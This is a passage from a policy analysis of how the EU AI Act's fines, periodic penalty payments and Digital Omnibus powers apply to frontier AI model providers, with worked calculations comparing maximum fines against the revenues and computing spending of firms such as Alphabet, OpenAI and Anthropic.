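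Meta could still earn credit by offering commitments during an investigation. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but it would still have all its duties under the Act and would lose the benefits of signing. Withdrawal therefore makes sense mainly for a firm that finds a particular measure more burdensome than the extra scrutiny.

### Several breaches or several models

If a provider releases two models without proper evaluations and then gives the Commission false information about both, Article 101 doesn't specify whether the 3 percent cap applies to each breach or to all of them together. Article 101 has no equivalent to the GDPR's rule that when a firm breaks several provisions through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious breach.

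In competition law the cap applies to each infringement separately, so the Commission could fine Google in three separate decisions between 2017 and 2019. The same approach to Article 101 of the AI Act would let the Commission impose one fine for the missing evaluations and another for the false answers, since these are different acts at different times. Separate fines for each of the two models would be harder to justify. If the provider skipped both evaluations under a single company policy, it could argue that it committed only one infringement. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the total would have to be proportionate.

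Separate caps for each infringement would matter most for a provider that already expects a very large fine. Under a single cap, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million in total. Once it expected a fine that large, the prospect of a higher one would no longer deter it from concealing evidence or neglecting a second model. Separate caps would preserve that deterrent because each new breach could add to the total. The Commission will probably avoid the issue at first by keeping the total of its early fines below 3 percent of the provider's turnover.

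### The missing daily penalty

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not give the Commission the power to impose them. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft. The sentence on codes of practice in the same paragraph lacks a verb, which suggests careless drafting. The Digital Omnibus did not correct either error.

The European Commission repeated the phrase in its implementing regulation, which sets time limits for imposing and collecting periodic penalty payments. Repeating it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose these payments on model providers, because an implementing regulation can add detail to a power in the Act but can't create a new penalty. A court would very probably annul a daily charge on a model provider.

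Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a firm up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day, and the total would exceed the AI Act's €300 million cap for such a firm after a little over seven months. Under the AI Act, a model provider that ignores a request for measures faces a single fine instead. If it continues to disobey, the Commission could treat this as a new infringement and fine it again, but it would have to send new preliminary findings and hear the provider each time.

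### What the courts can do with a fine

The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, which lets them replace the Commission's amount with their own, up to the cap. They can only uphold or annul most other Commission decisions.

The changes courts make to fines can be tiny. In the steel case, the Court of Justice of the European Union cut the fine on one producer, Ferriere Nord, from €2,237,000 to €2,165,000 because the Commission had, without a valid reason, given the firm a smaller discount than a competitor for each month it stayed out of part of the cartel. In 2007, in one of the rare increases, the General Court raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF by about €54,000.

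The steel judgment suggests that the first fine under Article 101 will affect later ones. If the Commission fines one provider lightly for a late incident report, the next provider to report late can demand equal treatment. A small first fine could therefore make larger fines harder to impose later, unless the Commission explains clearly why that case deserved leniency. Without a published method for setting fines, each side will also find it easier to argue that the court should choose a different amount.

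### Lower than the caps in other EU laws

The 3 percent cap is low by the standards of recent EU technology law:

| Law | Highest fine | With a turnover of €10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model providers | 3 percent or €15 million | €300 million |
| GDPR | 4 percent or €20 million | €400 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6 percent | €600 million |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | 7 percent or €35 million | €700 million |
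| Digital Markets Act | 10 percent, or 20 percent for some repeated breaches | €1 billion, or €2 billion |

Christoph sees some compensation in the AI Act's enforcement, because the Commission fines model providers directly, whereas the GDPR depends on national authorities, some of which are slow or short of staff. This is an advantage over the GDPR, but not over the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission also fines the largest platforms itself.

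Lawmakers gave no specific reason for choosing 3 percent. Recital 169 of the AI Act only calls for "appropriate levels of fines" on model providers. Lawmakers most likely copied the figure from Article 99, which sets the same 3 percent or €15 million for most breaches of the rules on AI systems. A provider that fails to mitigate a systemic risk therefore faces the same cap as a company that fails to label AI-generated images.

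Politics probably also kept the figure down. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final agreement on the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large models should follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. They worried that strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. With the three largest member states opposed to any immediate penalty, a cap as high as the 6 percent in the Digital Services Act had little chance.

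## Separate penalties for products built on a provider's own model

Most frontier providers also sell AI systems that run on their own models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini app. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission a second way to fine providers over these products, and it also allows a daily charge, which Article 101 does not.

### Which products the AI Office supervises

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed the model underneath. The Omnibus made that competence exclusive and widened it. The new Article 75(1), in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers two groups of systems:

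- Systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same undertaking.
- Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves count as one. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act once they have about 45 million monthly users in the EU.

xAI's chatbot Grok belongs to both groups, because xAI and the platform X have the same owner. A Microsoft product that runs on OpenAI's model is normally a matter for national authorities, since the two firms are not one undertaking. But if Microsoft builds it into its search engine Bing, the AI Office takes over.

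The first group has four exceptions:

- AI related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.
- Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply.
- Certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.
- Systems that help courts research and apply the law.

National authorities supervise these instead, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They also still supervise most users of the products. If a bank puts ChatGPT on its website, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the bank.

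### Inspections, commitments and publicity

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether goods on sale are safe. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether it is necessary.

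The AI Office can enter premises only in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in California, so an inspection of a European office may miss the engineers and records that matter most. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, demand access to a system and order a firm to keep its data.

Anyone can complain about a product. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into one, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act. If it finds a breach, it can bill the company for the full cost of the investigation, including staff. This is trivial for a frontier provider, though it could ease budget worries at a small office.

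The AI Office can also order a company to withdraw a product. If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, the general law on product safety checks lets the office require internet companies to restrict access to a website. The office has no comparable way to take a model offline if the provider refuses.

Under Article 75b, a firm can offer commitments during an investigation, and the AI Office can make them binding. If the Office considers them too weak to ensure compliance, it must reject them and give reasons. A firm that breaks a binding commitment risks daily payments as well as a fine.

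Article 75d sets out the company's right to a hearing and to see the file. It also requires the AI Office to publish its decisions, with the company's name and any penalty. Article 101, which covers fines on model providers, does not require publication. A firm that cares more about its reputation than about the fine may have more to fear from a product case, although the Commission would probably announce a large fine on a model provider too.

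These powers have a firm legal basis because they are in the final law itself. During the negotiations, both Parliament and the Council planned to leave the AI Office's enforcement powers, including fines, to an implementing act, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The powers are much harder to challenge than the interim measures against models, which the Commission created in its own implementing regulation.

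### Fines and daily payments

Under Article 75c, the AI Office first sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then adopt a decision that establishes the breach, orders the company to fix it within a reasonable period and imposes a fine. The caps come from Article 99:

- 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices.
- 3 percent or €15 million for other breaches, including disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment.
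- 1 percent or €7.5 million for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

For large firms the higher figure applies in each case.

On top of this, the AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments until the company obeys. The daily maximum is 5 percent of average daily turnover, as under the Digital Services Act, or about €1.37 million for a firm with a turnover of €10 billion. If $S$ is worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the number of days after which the payments pass 3 percent of turnover is

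$$n = \frac{0.03 \times S}{0.05 \times S / 365} = 0.6 \times 365 = 219$$

The answer is 219 days for any firm large enough for the percentage cap to apply, because turnover cancels out. A firm that refused to comply for a full year would owe up to 5 percent of its turnover in daily payments, in addition to the fine.

This assumes that the limit is 5% of average daily turnover, although the provision is badly drafted. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* gives the daily limit as "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Taken literally, the second half would allow €500 million a day for the same firm, which would add up to its entire annual turnover in 20 days. The Digital Services Act has the same wording, and lawmakers evidently meant average daily turnover in both. The payments must also be proportionate.

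Daily payments give a firm a reason not to stall even if it already expects the maximum fine, because every extra day costs money. The AI Office can also use them early in an investigation to enforce a binding request for information or an inspection. They don't cover the period before the first order, because they run only from a date that the AI Office sets in a decision.

Daily penalty payments are also better at forcing cheap changes than expensive ones. Suppose the firm with €10 billion in turnover sells €1 billion of chatbot subscriptions a year in the EU, or about €2.74 million a day. If the AI Office orders it to add a label, paying €1.37 million a day to avoid the work would make no financial sense. If the AI Office orders it to withdraw the chatbot, the firm loses twice as much revenue by obeying as it would pay under the maximum daily penalty. In general, the maximum payment is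 smaller than the lost sales whenever the product's EU sales exceed 5 percent of the firm's worldwide turnover. Withdrawing the chatbot would save some computing costs, and the fine comes on top of the daily payments, but a firm that thought only about money might still refuse for a while.

### A defective chatbot on a defective model

Suppose that in January 2027 the same firm releases a model with systemic risk and a chatbot that runs on it, and both have serious defects. The table shows the penalty for each breach.

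| Breach | Legal basis | Highest fine | Daily payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm skipped required tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Article 101 | €300 million | No |
| It gave the AI Office false information about the model | Article 101 | €300 million | No |
| The chatbot doesn't tell users that they are talking to a machine | Article 75c | €300 million | Yes, until the firm obeys an order to fix it |
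| The chatbot readily makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and has no adequate safeguards | Article 75c | €700 million | Yes, until the firm obeys an order to fix it |
| The firm gave the AI Office false information about the chatbot | Article 75c | €100 million | Yes, until it answers a binding request correctly |

The Omnibus added systems that make such images to the prohibited practices, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers a general chatbot only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

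The amounts are hard to justify as a set. A lie about the model can draw a fine three times as large as a lie about the chatbot, although the AI Office depends on honest answers in both cases. The stronger penalties also apply to the less dangerous defects, at least if the model can break into company networks. The product rules now in force mostly concern banned uses and transparency. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, including requirements on risk management and cybersecurity, start in December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, they will cover a chatbot only if its intended uses include a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants.

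### Whether a model breach can lead to daily payments

The Commission could argue from the literal text that Article 75c covers the skipped tests. The article applies to an "operator" that comes under the AI Office's product supervision, and the Act's definition of a provider includes firms that develop models. Article 75c then allows fines for infringing "any applicable provision of this Regulation", even one that Article 99 doesn't list. The firm is such an operator because of its chatbot, and the duty to test its model applies to it. On this reading, a frontier provider would face daily payments for neglecting its duties for the model as soon as it also sold a product.

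A court would probably reject this. Article 75(1) gives the AI Office its competence over obligations "in relation to" the listed AI systems, and the duty to evaluate a model exists whether or not the provider has a chatbot. The Act has a separate chapter of duties for models, separate investigative powers and a separate article on fines, which the Omnibus did not change. If Article 75c covered model duties as well, Article 101 would matter only for firms without products of their own. The European Commission mentioned only fines when it described Article 101 in the recitals of its July 2026 regulation on model cases. EU courts also read penalties narrowly when the wording is unclear.

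The most useful indirect route is an order to repair the product. If the chatbot makes banned images because of how the firm trained the model, the AI Office can order the firm to bring the chatbot into compliance and charge the firm a daily penalty until it does. The firm may have to retrain the model, but it would usually prefer to add a filter to the chatbot. That leaves the model unchanged for everyone who uses it through an API.

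The AI Office might also use a product investigation to collect evidence about the model. Under Article 75a, it may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the model duties. While inspecting the provider over the chatbot's missing notice, the AI Office could find an internal email about the skipped tests. In competition law, the Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux* (1989) that the Commission may open a new inquiry to verify something it came across by chance. But in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015) the Court annulled inspections because the Commission had told its inspectors in advance about a second suspicion outside their mandate. By analogy, the AI Office could follow up on the email if it was found by chance, but couldn't use the missing notice as a pretext to search for it.

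None of these routes works against a firm that offers only a model, for example as downloadable weights, so such a firm can't face daily payments. That gives a provider a small reason to leave products to other companies, but the leading firms earn far too much from their own products for it to matter.

### Punishing the same conduct twice

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second trial or punishment for an offence that a final decision has already dealt with. In *bpost* (2022), the main modern case, the postal regulator and the competition authority had both fined a Belgian postal company over the same discount scheme. The Court of Justice held that two offences are the same if their material facts are the same, however the law classifies them. Two sets of proceedings can still be lawful if they pursue complementary aims under clear rules, the authorities coordinate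 and act close together in time, and the total penalty is proportionate.

In the example, the skipped tests and the missing notice are plainly different facts, so the Commission can fine the firm for both. Two fines for the sexual images are harder to justify. If the firm released the model knowing that it made them and added no safeguards anywhere, the Commission might see both a prohibited practice in the chatbot and a failure to mitigate a systemic risk in the model, but both cases would rest on the same decision. If the Commission fined the firm for the chatbot and opened the model case years later, the firm would have a good defence. The Commission would do better to run the cases together and justify the total fine, or to bring only the chatbot case, where the cap is higher.

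Daily payments should not raise this problem, because they are meant to make a firm comply in the future, and continuing to disobey after a decision is new conduct.

The Digital Services Act adds a third possible fine for AI in large platforms. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the authorities should take account of earlier final fines for the same conduct. The recital also says that the Commission may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees, which a company under investigation will rarely do. The AI Office may therefore have to request documents that another department of the Commission already has. It is supposed to look first at the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, but it can still investigate afterwards.

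### The draft regulation of October 2026

The Commission published a draft implementing regulation for product cases on 12 October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft covers access to the file, business secrets and the time limits for imposing and collecting fines. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Both this rule and the plan to let only a company's outside advisers see the fuller file closely follow the July regulation for models.

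The consultation closed on 9 November. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, broadly supported the safeguards and limitation periods. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The first request matters for detecting violations, because a business customer or former employee who fears exposure may never come forward.

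The Commission planned to adopt the regulation in the last quarter of 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December. The delay gives companies little protection. Article 75c already contains the five-year periods, and the period for a fine can't run out before August 2031 for a breach of the product rules that began to apply in August 2026. The Commission therefore has plenty of time to settle what restarts it. It can also open investigations in the meantime, because the Act itself gives it the powers to request information, inspect and impose daily payments.

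## The maximum fine compared with what frontier firms earn and spend

The Commission could fine Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to about €10.7 billion based on its 2025 turnover. The maximum for Anthropic is about €120 million, because the cap depends on the previous year's turnover and Anthropic's was still small in 2025. By autumn 2026, however, Anthropic's sales were running at more than a sixth of Alphabet's rate.

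The table converts dollars at $1.13 to the euro, roughly the average rate for 2025.

| Provider | Turnover in the base year | Cap | Latest revenue rate per year | Yearly spending on computing | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403bn (2025) | €10.7bn | $455bn (late 2025) | $91bn | $132bn net profit |
| Microsoft | $282bn (year to June 2025) | €7.5bn | $325bn (late 2025) | $88bn | $102bn net profit |
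| Meta | $201bn (2025) | €5.3bn | $240bn (late 2025) | $72bn | $60bn net profit |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | $19bn (2025, estimate) | €500m (estimate) | $30bn from AI alone (third quarter of 2026) | $66bn (estimate from the same quarter) | Operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $13.1bn (2025) | €347m | $50bn (September 2026) | $17.2bn (estimate) | $20.9bn operating loss |
| Anthropic | $4.6bn (2025) | €122m | $81bn (October 2026) | $7.3bn | $8.1bn operating loss |
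| Mistral | Under €300m (2025, estimate) | €15m | Over $400m (early 2026) | Not published | Not published |

The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta come from their published results. Their computing figures are total capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and chips. Microsoft's sales were growing by about 17 percent a year in late 2025, so its maximum fine based on sales in the year to June 2026 is probably nearer €8.8 billion.

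OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. Its 2025 figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), for which Zitron saw the audited documents. The Financial Times reported the same totals, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The computing figure is what OpenAI paid Microsoft, so it leaves out other suppliers, and it includes some marketing costs. Anthropic's loss and computing bill come from a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). Both companies' net losses were far larger than their operating losses, at $38.5 billion for OpenAI and $42 billion for Anthropic, mainly because financing that could turn into shares had risen in value. That rise cost them no cash, so the operating loss is the better guide to what they can afford.

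The SpaceX turnover combines the company's 2025 revenue before it bought xAI, which Reuters put at $15 billion to $16 billion, with about $3 billion from the AI business. The second figure is roughly four times the $813 million that EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports for the third quarter of 2025. Mistral's 2025 turnover was well below €500 million, so its maximum fine is the fixed €15 million.

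### Growth since the base year

Three percent of a year's revenue is about 11 days of sales ($0.03 \times 365 = 10.95$). If a firm has grown since the base year, it earns the same amount in less time. Let $m$ be its current yearly revenue rate divided by its turnover in the base year. The cap then equals

$$\frac{10.95}{m}\ \text{days of current sales}$$

If a firm's revenue has tripled since the year used to calculate the fine, the maximum fine equals 3.7 days of current sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026 was 3.8 times its 2025 turnover, so its maximum fine equaled 2.9 days of sales. Anthropic's was almost 18 times its 2025 turnover, so its maximum fine equaled about 15 hours of sales. Alphabet's maximum fine still equals nearly 10 days of sales.

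A run rate scales revenue from a recent period, often one month, up to a full year, so it overstates annual revenue if that period was unusually good. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026) and warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). OpenAI's $50 billion run rate was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

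The two firms also count sales differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Two firms with identical customers could therefore face different maximum fines, unless the Commission adjusts the figures.

The 15-hour figure has little practical importance. "Preceding financial year" probably means the year before the Commission's decision, so from 1 January 2027 the maximum fine would be based on 2026 turnover. The Commission is very unlikely to complete a case before then.

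| Provider | Cap on 2025 turnover | Cap on 2026 turnover (estimate) | New cap in days of current sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €347m | €930m | 7.6 |
| Anthropic | €122m | €1.4bn | 7.2 |

Both estimates assume that revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 will be a quarter of the latest annual rate. The estimate for Anthropic adds this to revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, a figure from the prospectus cited in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. On this estimate, Anthropic's maximum fine rises almost twelvefold overnight.

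Under the other reading, in which the base is the year before the infringement, a growing firm's maximum fine would be much lower. Anthropic could owe at most €122 million for a breach in 2026, however much it had grown by the time of the decision. Its maximum fine would differ between the two readings by about €1.3 billion if the Commission decided the case in 2027, and probably by more later. Any fine near the new cap would almost certainly lead to litigation over which reading is correct.

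### A diversified group and a young laboratory

The Commission can base a large group's fine on sales unrelated to AI models. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and it gave its Llama models away, but a serious breach involving a free model could still cost it up to €5.3 billion. If the Commission counts the sales of xAI's whole group, it would include SpaceX's income from leasing computing capacity to other firms. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) lists those leases, Grok and the purchase of the coding company Cursor among the sources of SpaceX's AI revenue.

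For a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, almost all the turnover used to calculate the fine comes from models and the products built on them. The maximum fine is therefore small compared with what the firm could gain by breaking the rules. Calculated on 2025 turnover, it equals 13 percent of Alphabet's yearly capital spending and 8 percent of Meta's, but only about 2 percent of what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Capital spending is a broader measure, since it also covers data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of the difference.

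A maximum fine would take 8 to 10 percent of a year's net profit from Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. That would hurt, but each could pay it out of a few weeks' earnings. A firm that loses money has to pay out of its investors' capital, which might make a fine a stronger deterrent, but the maximum fines for OpenAI and Anthropic are too small for this to matter much. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, or about $118 million a day, so a maximum fine on its 2025 turnover would equal a little over three days of losses at that rate. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The maximum fine on its 2025 turnover is about a thousandth of that, and the estimated cap for 2027 is little more than a hundredth.

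A fine would be harder to pay if investors stopped supplying money. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. In a downturn, a company with bills that large might struggle to find another billion dollars for a fine. But the Commission would have to consider whether the company could pay, and politicians would probably press the Commission not to push one that was already struggling towards insolvency.

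Mistral's maximum fine is the largest relative to sales, because the cap is never lower than €15 million. If its 2025 turnover was €300 million, which is probably a high estimate, €15 million would be 5 percent of turnover, or 18 days of sales. That is still modest for a company that raised €1.7 billion in a September 2025 funding round.

### A worked example

Whether a fine deters a firm depends on how much of its income the fine would take, how much it would gain from the breach, and how likely it is to be fined.

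Take a firm with a turnover of €10 billion last year, whose cap is €300 million. Assume that it gains €125 million by skipping a safety step, that it is indifferent to risk, and that any fine will be the maximum. Skipping the step pays unless the probability of the fine is above

$$p^{*} = \frac{125}{300} \approx 42\%$$

Now assume that the fine comes three years after the gain and that the firm discounts future payments at 15 percent a year. The €300 million is then worth only about €197 million to the firm when it decides, and the threshold rises to

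$$p^{*} = \frac{125 \times 1.15^{3}}{300} \approx 63\%$$

If the firm's turnover also grows by 15 percent a year until the decision, the growth in the cap offsets the discount, and the threshold returns to 42 percent.

The result depends heavily on both the gain and the fine. The next table gives the minimum probability of being fined that would deter the same firm. A dash means no probability is high enough.

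| Gain from the breach | €300m fine, at once | €300m fine, after three years | €100m fine, after three years | €30m fine, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3m | 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 15% |
| €25m | 8% | 13% | 38% | – |
| €125m | 42% | 63% | – | – |
| €250m | 83% | – | – | – |

A fine of a tenth of the cap, which is quite possible for a first offence, would deter a firm only if breaking the rules saved it little. To deter a firm from taking a €125 million saving, the Commission would have to impose about 42 percent of the cap, even if it were certain to catch the firm and fined it at once. If the fine came three years later and the firm's turnover had not grown, it would have to be at least €190 million.

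The €125 million is assumed, but not outlandish. Suppose a new model raises the firm's sales by a quarter, or about €6.8 million a day. If a proper evaluation would delay the release by 18 days, skipping it would bring in roughly €125 million of extra revenue.

This calculation works for any firm large enough for the percentage cap. Let $x$ be the extra sales from the new model as a share of current sales, and $D$ the number of days by which the firm brings the release forward. The gain is $x \times D / 365$ of a year's current revenue, and the cap is 3 percent of the base year's. Leaving out the discount for delay,

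$$p^{*} = \frac{x \times m \times D}{10.95}$$

The threshold depends on how much the firm's revenue has grown since the base year. The firm's size doesn't affect it, because a bigger firm has both a higher cap and more to gain from an early launch. With $x$ at 25 percent and a delay of 18 days, the threshold for a firm whose revenue has tripled would be above 120 percent, so no lawful fine could deter it.

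Anthropic's figures show how much the base year can matter. If a new model adds 5 percent to its sales and testing would delay the release by two weeks, skipping the tests would bring in about $155 million in extra sales at an annual revenue rate of $81 billion. The maximum fine based on 2025 turnover is about $138 million, which is less than that gain. Based on estimated 2026 turnover, the maximum is $1.6 billion, so a 10 percent chance of incurring it would be enough for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

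Extra revenue overstates the gain, because the firm must pay for the computing to serve new customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. If computing takes the same share of extra revenue, the firm keeps at most 42 cents of each extra dollar, and the 42 percent threshold falls to about 17 percent. Anthropic's spending also includes training, so the share the firm keeps is probably somewhat higher.

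However, counting only a few weeks' sales leaves out the value of being first. Customers who build their products around one model may stay with it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read Anthropic's prospectus in detail, reports that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants most such restraint to apply to the whole industry. A firm that sees competition this way may value a few weeks' lead far more than the sales it makes in that time.

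### Which duties are cheap to meet

There are few published estimates of what the model duties cost. The best-known figures come from a 2021 study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies and others, which estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Those figures are for makers of high-risk AI systems. A frontier provider will spend more, since its models are more complicated and its engineers more expensive.

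If documentation, the copyright policy and the information for downstream companies instead take 20 full-time employees at €400,000 each, they cost €8 million a year. For the firm with a €300 million cap, complying costs less than the expected fine if the chance of a maximum fine is above 2.7 percent, or 4 percent if the fine comes three years later. For a fine of a tenth of the cap, the chance would have to be above 27 percent, or 41 percent with the delay. A firm that expects a small, late fine might therefore save money by skipping even this paperwork, but the saving is so small that few executives would take any legal risk for it.

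The training summary costs little to write, but publishing it may lead to expensive lawsuits. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about eleven times the maximum fine on its 2025 turnover, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A provider whose summary would reveal similar sources therefore has a reason to leave them out. The fine alone would do little to deter this, though concealment could hurt the provider in a later copyright case.

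The direct cost of model evaluations is fairly low by a frontier firm's standards. In 2025 the Commission offered contractors about €9 million to help it test models for several kinds of systemic risk. A provider tests more often and in more depth, but even €30 million a year would be less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. A firm that skipped evaluations would usually do so to avoid delaying a release rather than to save that money, and how much it would lose from a delay depends on competition.

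Incident reports also take little work to write. A provider that hides an incident is usually trying to avoid publicity, lawsuits or an investigation, which could easily hurt it more than the work of reporting would.

Mitigation can be the most expensive duty, because it may mean turning customers away. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to Sacra. A fine of 3 percent of the same revenue would be smaller. Many of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, such as those who only resold access, and the AI Act doesn't require a provider to drop everyone who breaks its terms. But if an effective safeguard against misuse cost a provider even half of such revenue, it would lose close to the maximum fine every year, though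 it would save the cost of serving those customers. Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that stronger safeguards can limit how it deploys models or delay their release.

The cost of adequate security is harder to estimate. Protecting model weights from theft requires specialised staff and hardware, and can slow down researchers who use the weights every day. A provider already has strong reasons to keep competitors from stealing the weights, its most valuable asset, so it would probably pay for much of this security without the Act.

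### What losing the EU market would cost

An order to withdraw a model could cost a provider more than the fine, if the Commission were willing to issue one. If the EU brings in a share $s$ of a firm's revenue, the number of days without EU sales that would cost as much revenue as the maximum fine is

$$d = \frac{10.95}{s \times m}$$

If a firm's revenue is stable, the maximum fine equals 55 days of its EU revenue when the EU accounts for 20 percent of its total revenue, and 110 days when the EU accounts for 10 percent.

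Companies rarely report their EU revenue separately. Meta has come closest, telling investors that the European Economic Area and Switzerland brought in 16 percent of its revenue in 2024. At that share, 68 days of exclusion from the whole region would cost Meta as much as the maximum fine. Alphabet earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which it reports as one region. That includes the United Kingdom, one of Google's biggest markets, so the EU probably accounts for around a fifth of Alphabet's revenue. Microsoft's annual report divides revenue only between the United States, which accounts for about half, and the rest of the world.

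Any figure for the EU's share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue is a guess. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU when ChatGPT as a whole had about 800 million weekly users worldwide. The two numbers measure different things, but they make a share of around 15 percent plausible, and Europeans may pay more than the average user. At 15 percent, OpenAI would lose as much revenue in 19 days of exclusion from the EU as its maximum fine on 2025 turnover, and Anthropic would in four days. Once 2026 becomes the base year, it would take about 50 days for both.

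These figures cover a firm's entire EU business, so they overstate the effect of an order against one model. If most customers switched to the firm's previous model and it lost only a fifth of its EU revenue, the periods would be five times as long.

A firm that loses customers normally saves the cost of serving them, so its profit falls by less than its revenue. Frontier providers would save less because they have signed long computing contracts. Dina reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments, about 80 percent of which the company either couldn't cancel or had to pay for regardless of use. With these costs fixed, most of the lost EU revenue would come out of the operating result.

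That is true only if the computing capacity would otherwise sit idle. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid about $5 billion for short-term computing at higher prices, which suggests it didn't have enough for its existing customers. A provider in that position could move the capacity it had used in Europe to customers elsewhere, or let some expensive contracts expire. Losing the EU for a month or two during a shortage might cost it little. It would cost much more if demand weakened and the contracts kept running.

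### A cost of doing business or a matter for the board

Critics can make a strong case from these numbers that the maximum fine is just a cost of doing business. Anthropic cut its prices to compete, and estimated that the cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than four times the maximum fine on its 2025 turnover. A company that gives up that much for market share could treat a fine the same way and set money aside for it, as it does for lawsuits.

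This argument is convincing for duties that delay a release or turn away paying customers, but much weaker for other duties. A rich firm has no reason to risk €100 million to save €8 million merely because it could afford the loss. Campaigners compare fines with revenue because the comparison shows how little a fine would hurt the firm, but it doesn't measure what the firm would gain by not complying.

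The opposite conclusion, that fines of this size are bound to reach the board, is hard to dispute for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors often use 5 percent of annual pre-tax profit as a first test of whether an amount matters to investors, and a maximum fine would exceed that at all three companies. Alphabet's directors would want to know why a single model release had exposed the group to a €10 billion penalty. A team that wanted to launch two weeks early would have to explain to colleagues in advertising and cloud computing why its schedule was worth the risk, when its own product might bring in only a small part of the group's sales.

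The estimated maximum fines for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2027 are around a billion euros or more, which a board would also notice but which might not change its decision. Directors who have approved hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts are used to large risks, and they would also hear how many customers the company might lose by delaying.

Anthropic's move to the stock market may add some pressure, because listed companies have to tell investors about serious legal risks and their share price can fall when an investigation becomes public. But shareholders will have limited power to influence the company's decisions. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board. Anthropic must also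 balance its shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's board might therefore follow the safety rules even when breaking them would be more profitable, or pay a fine for a release it considered right, and in either case the size of the maximum fine would matter little.

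## What earlier fines on large technology firms achieved

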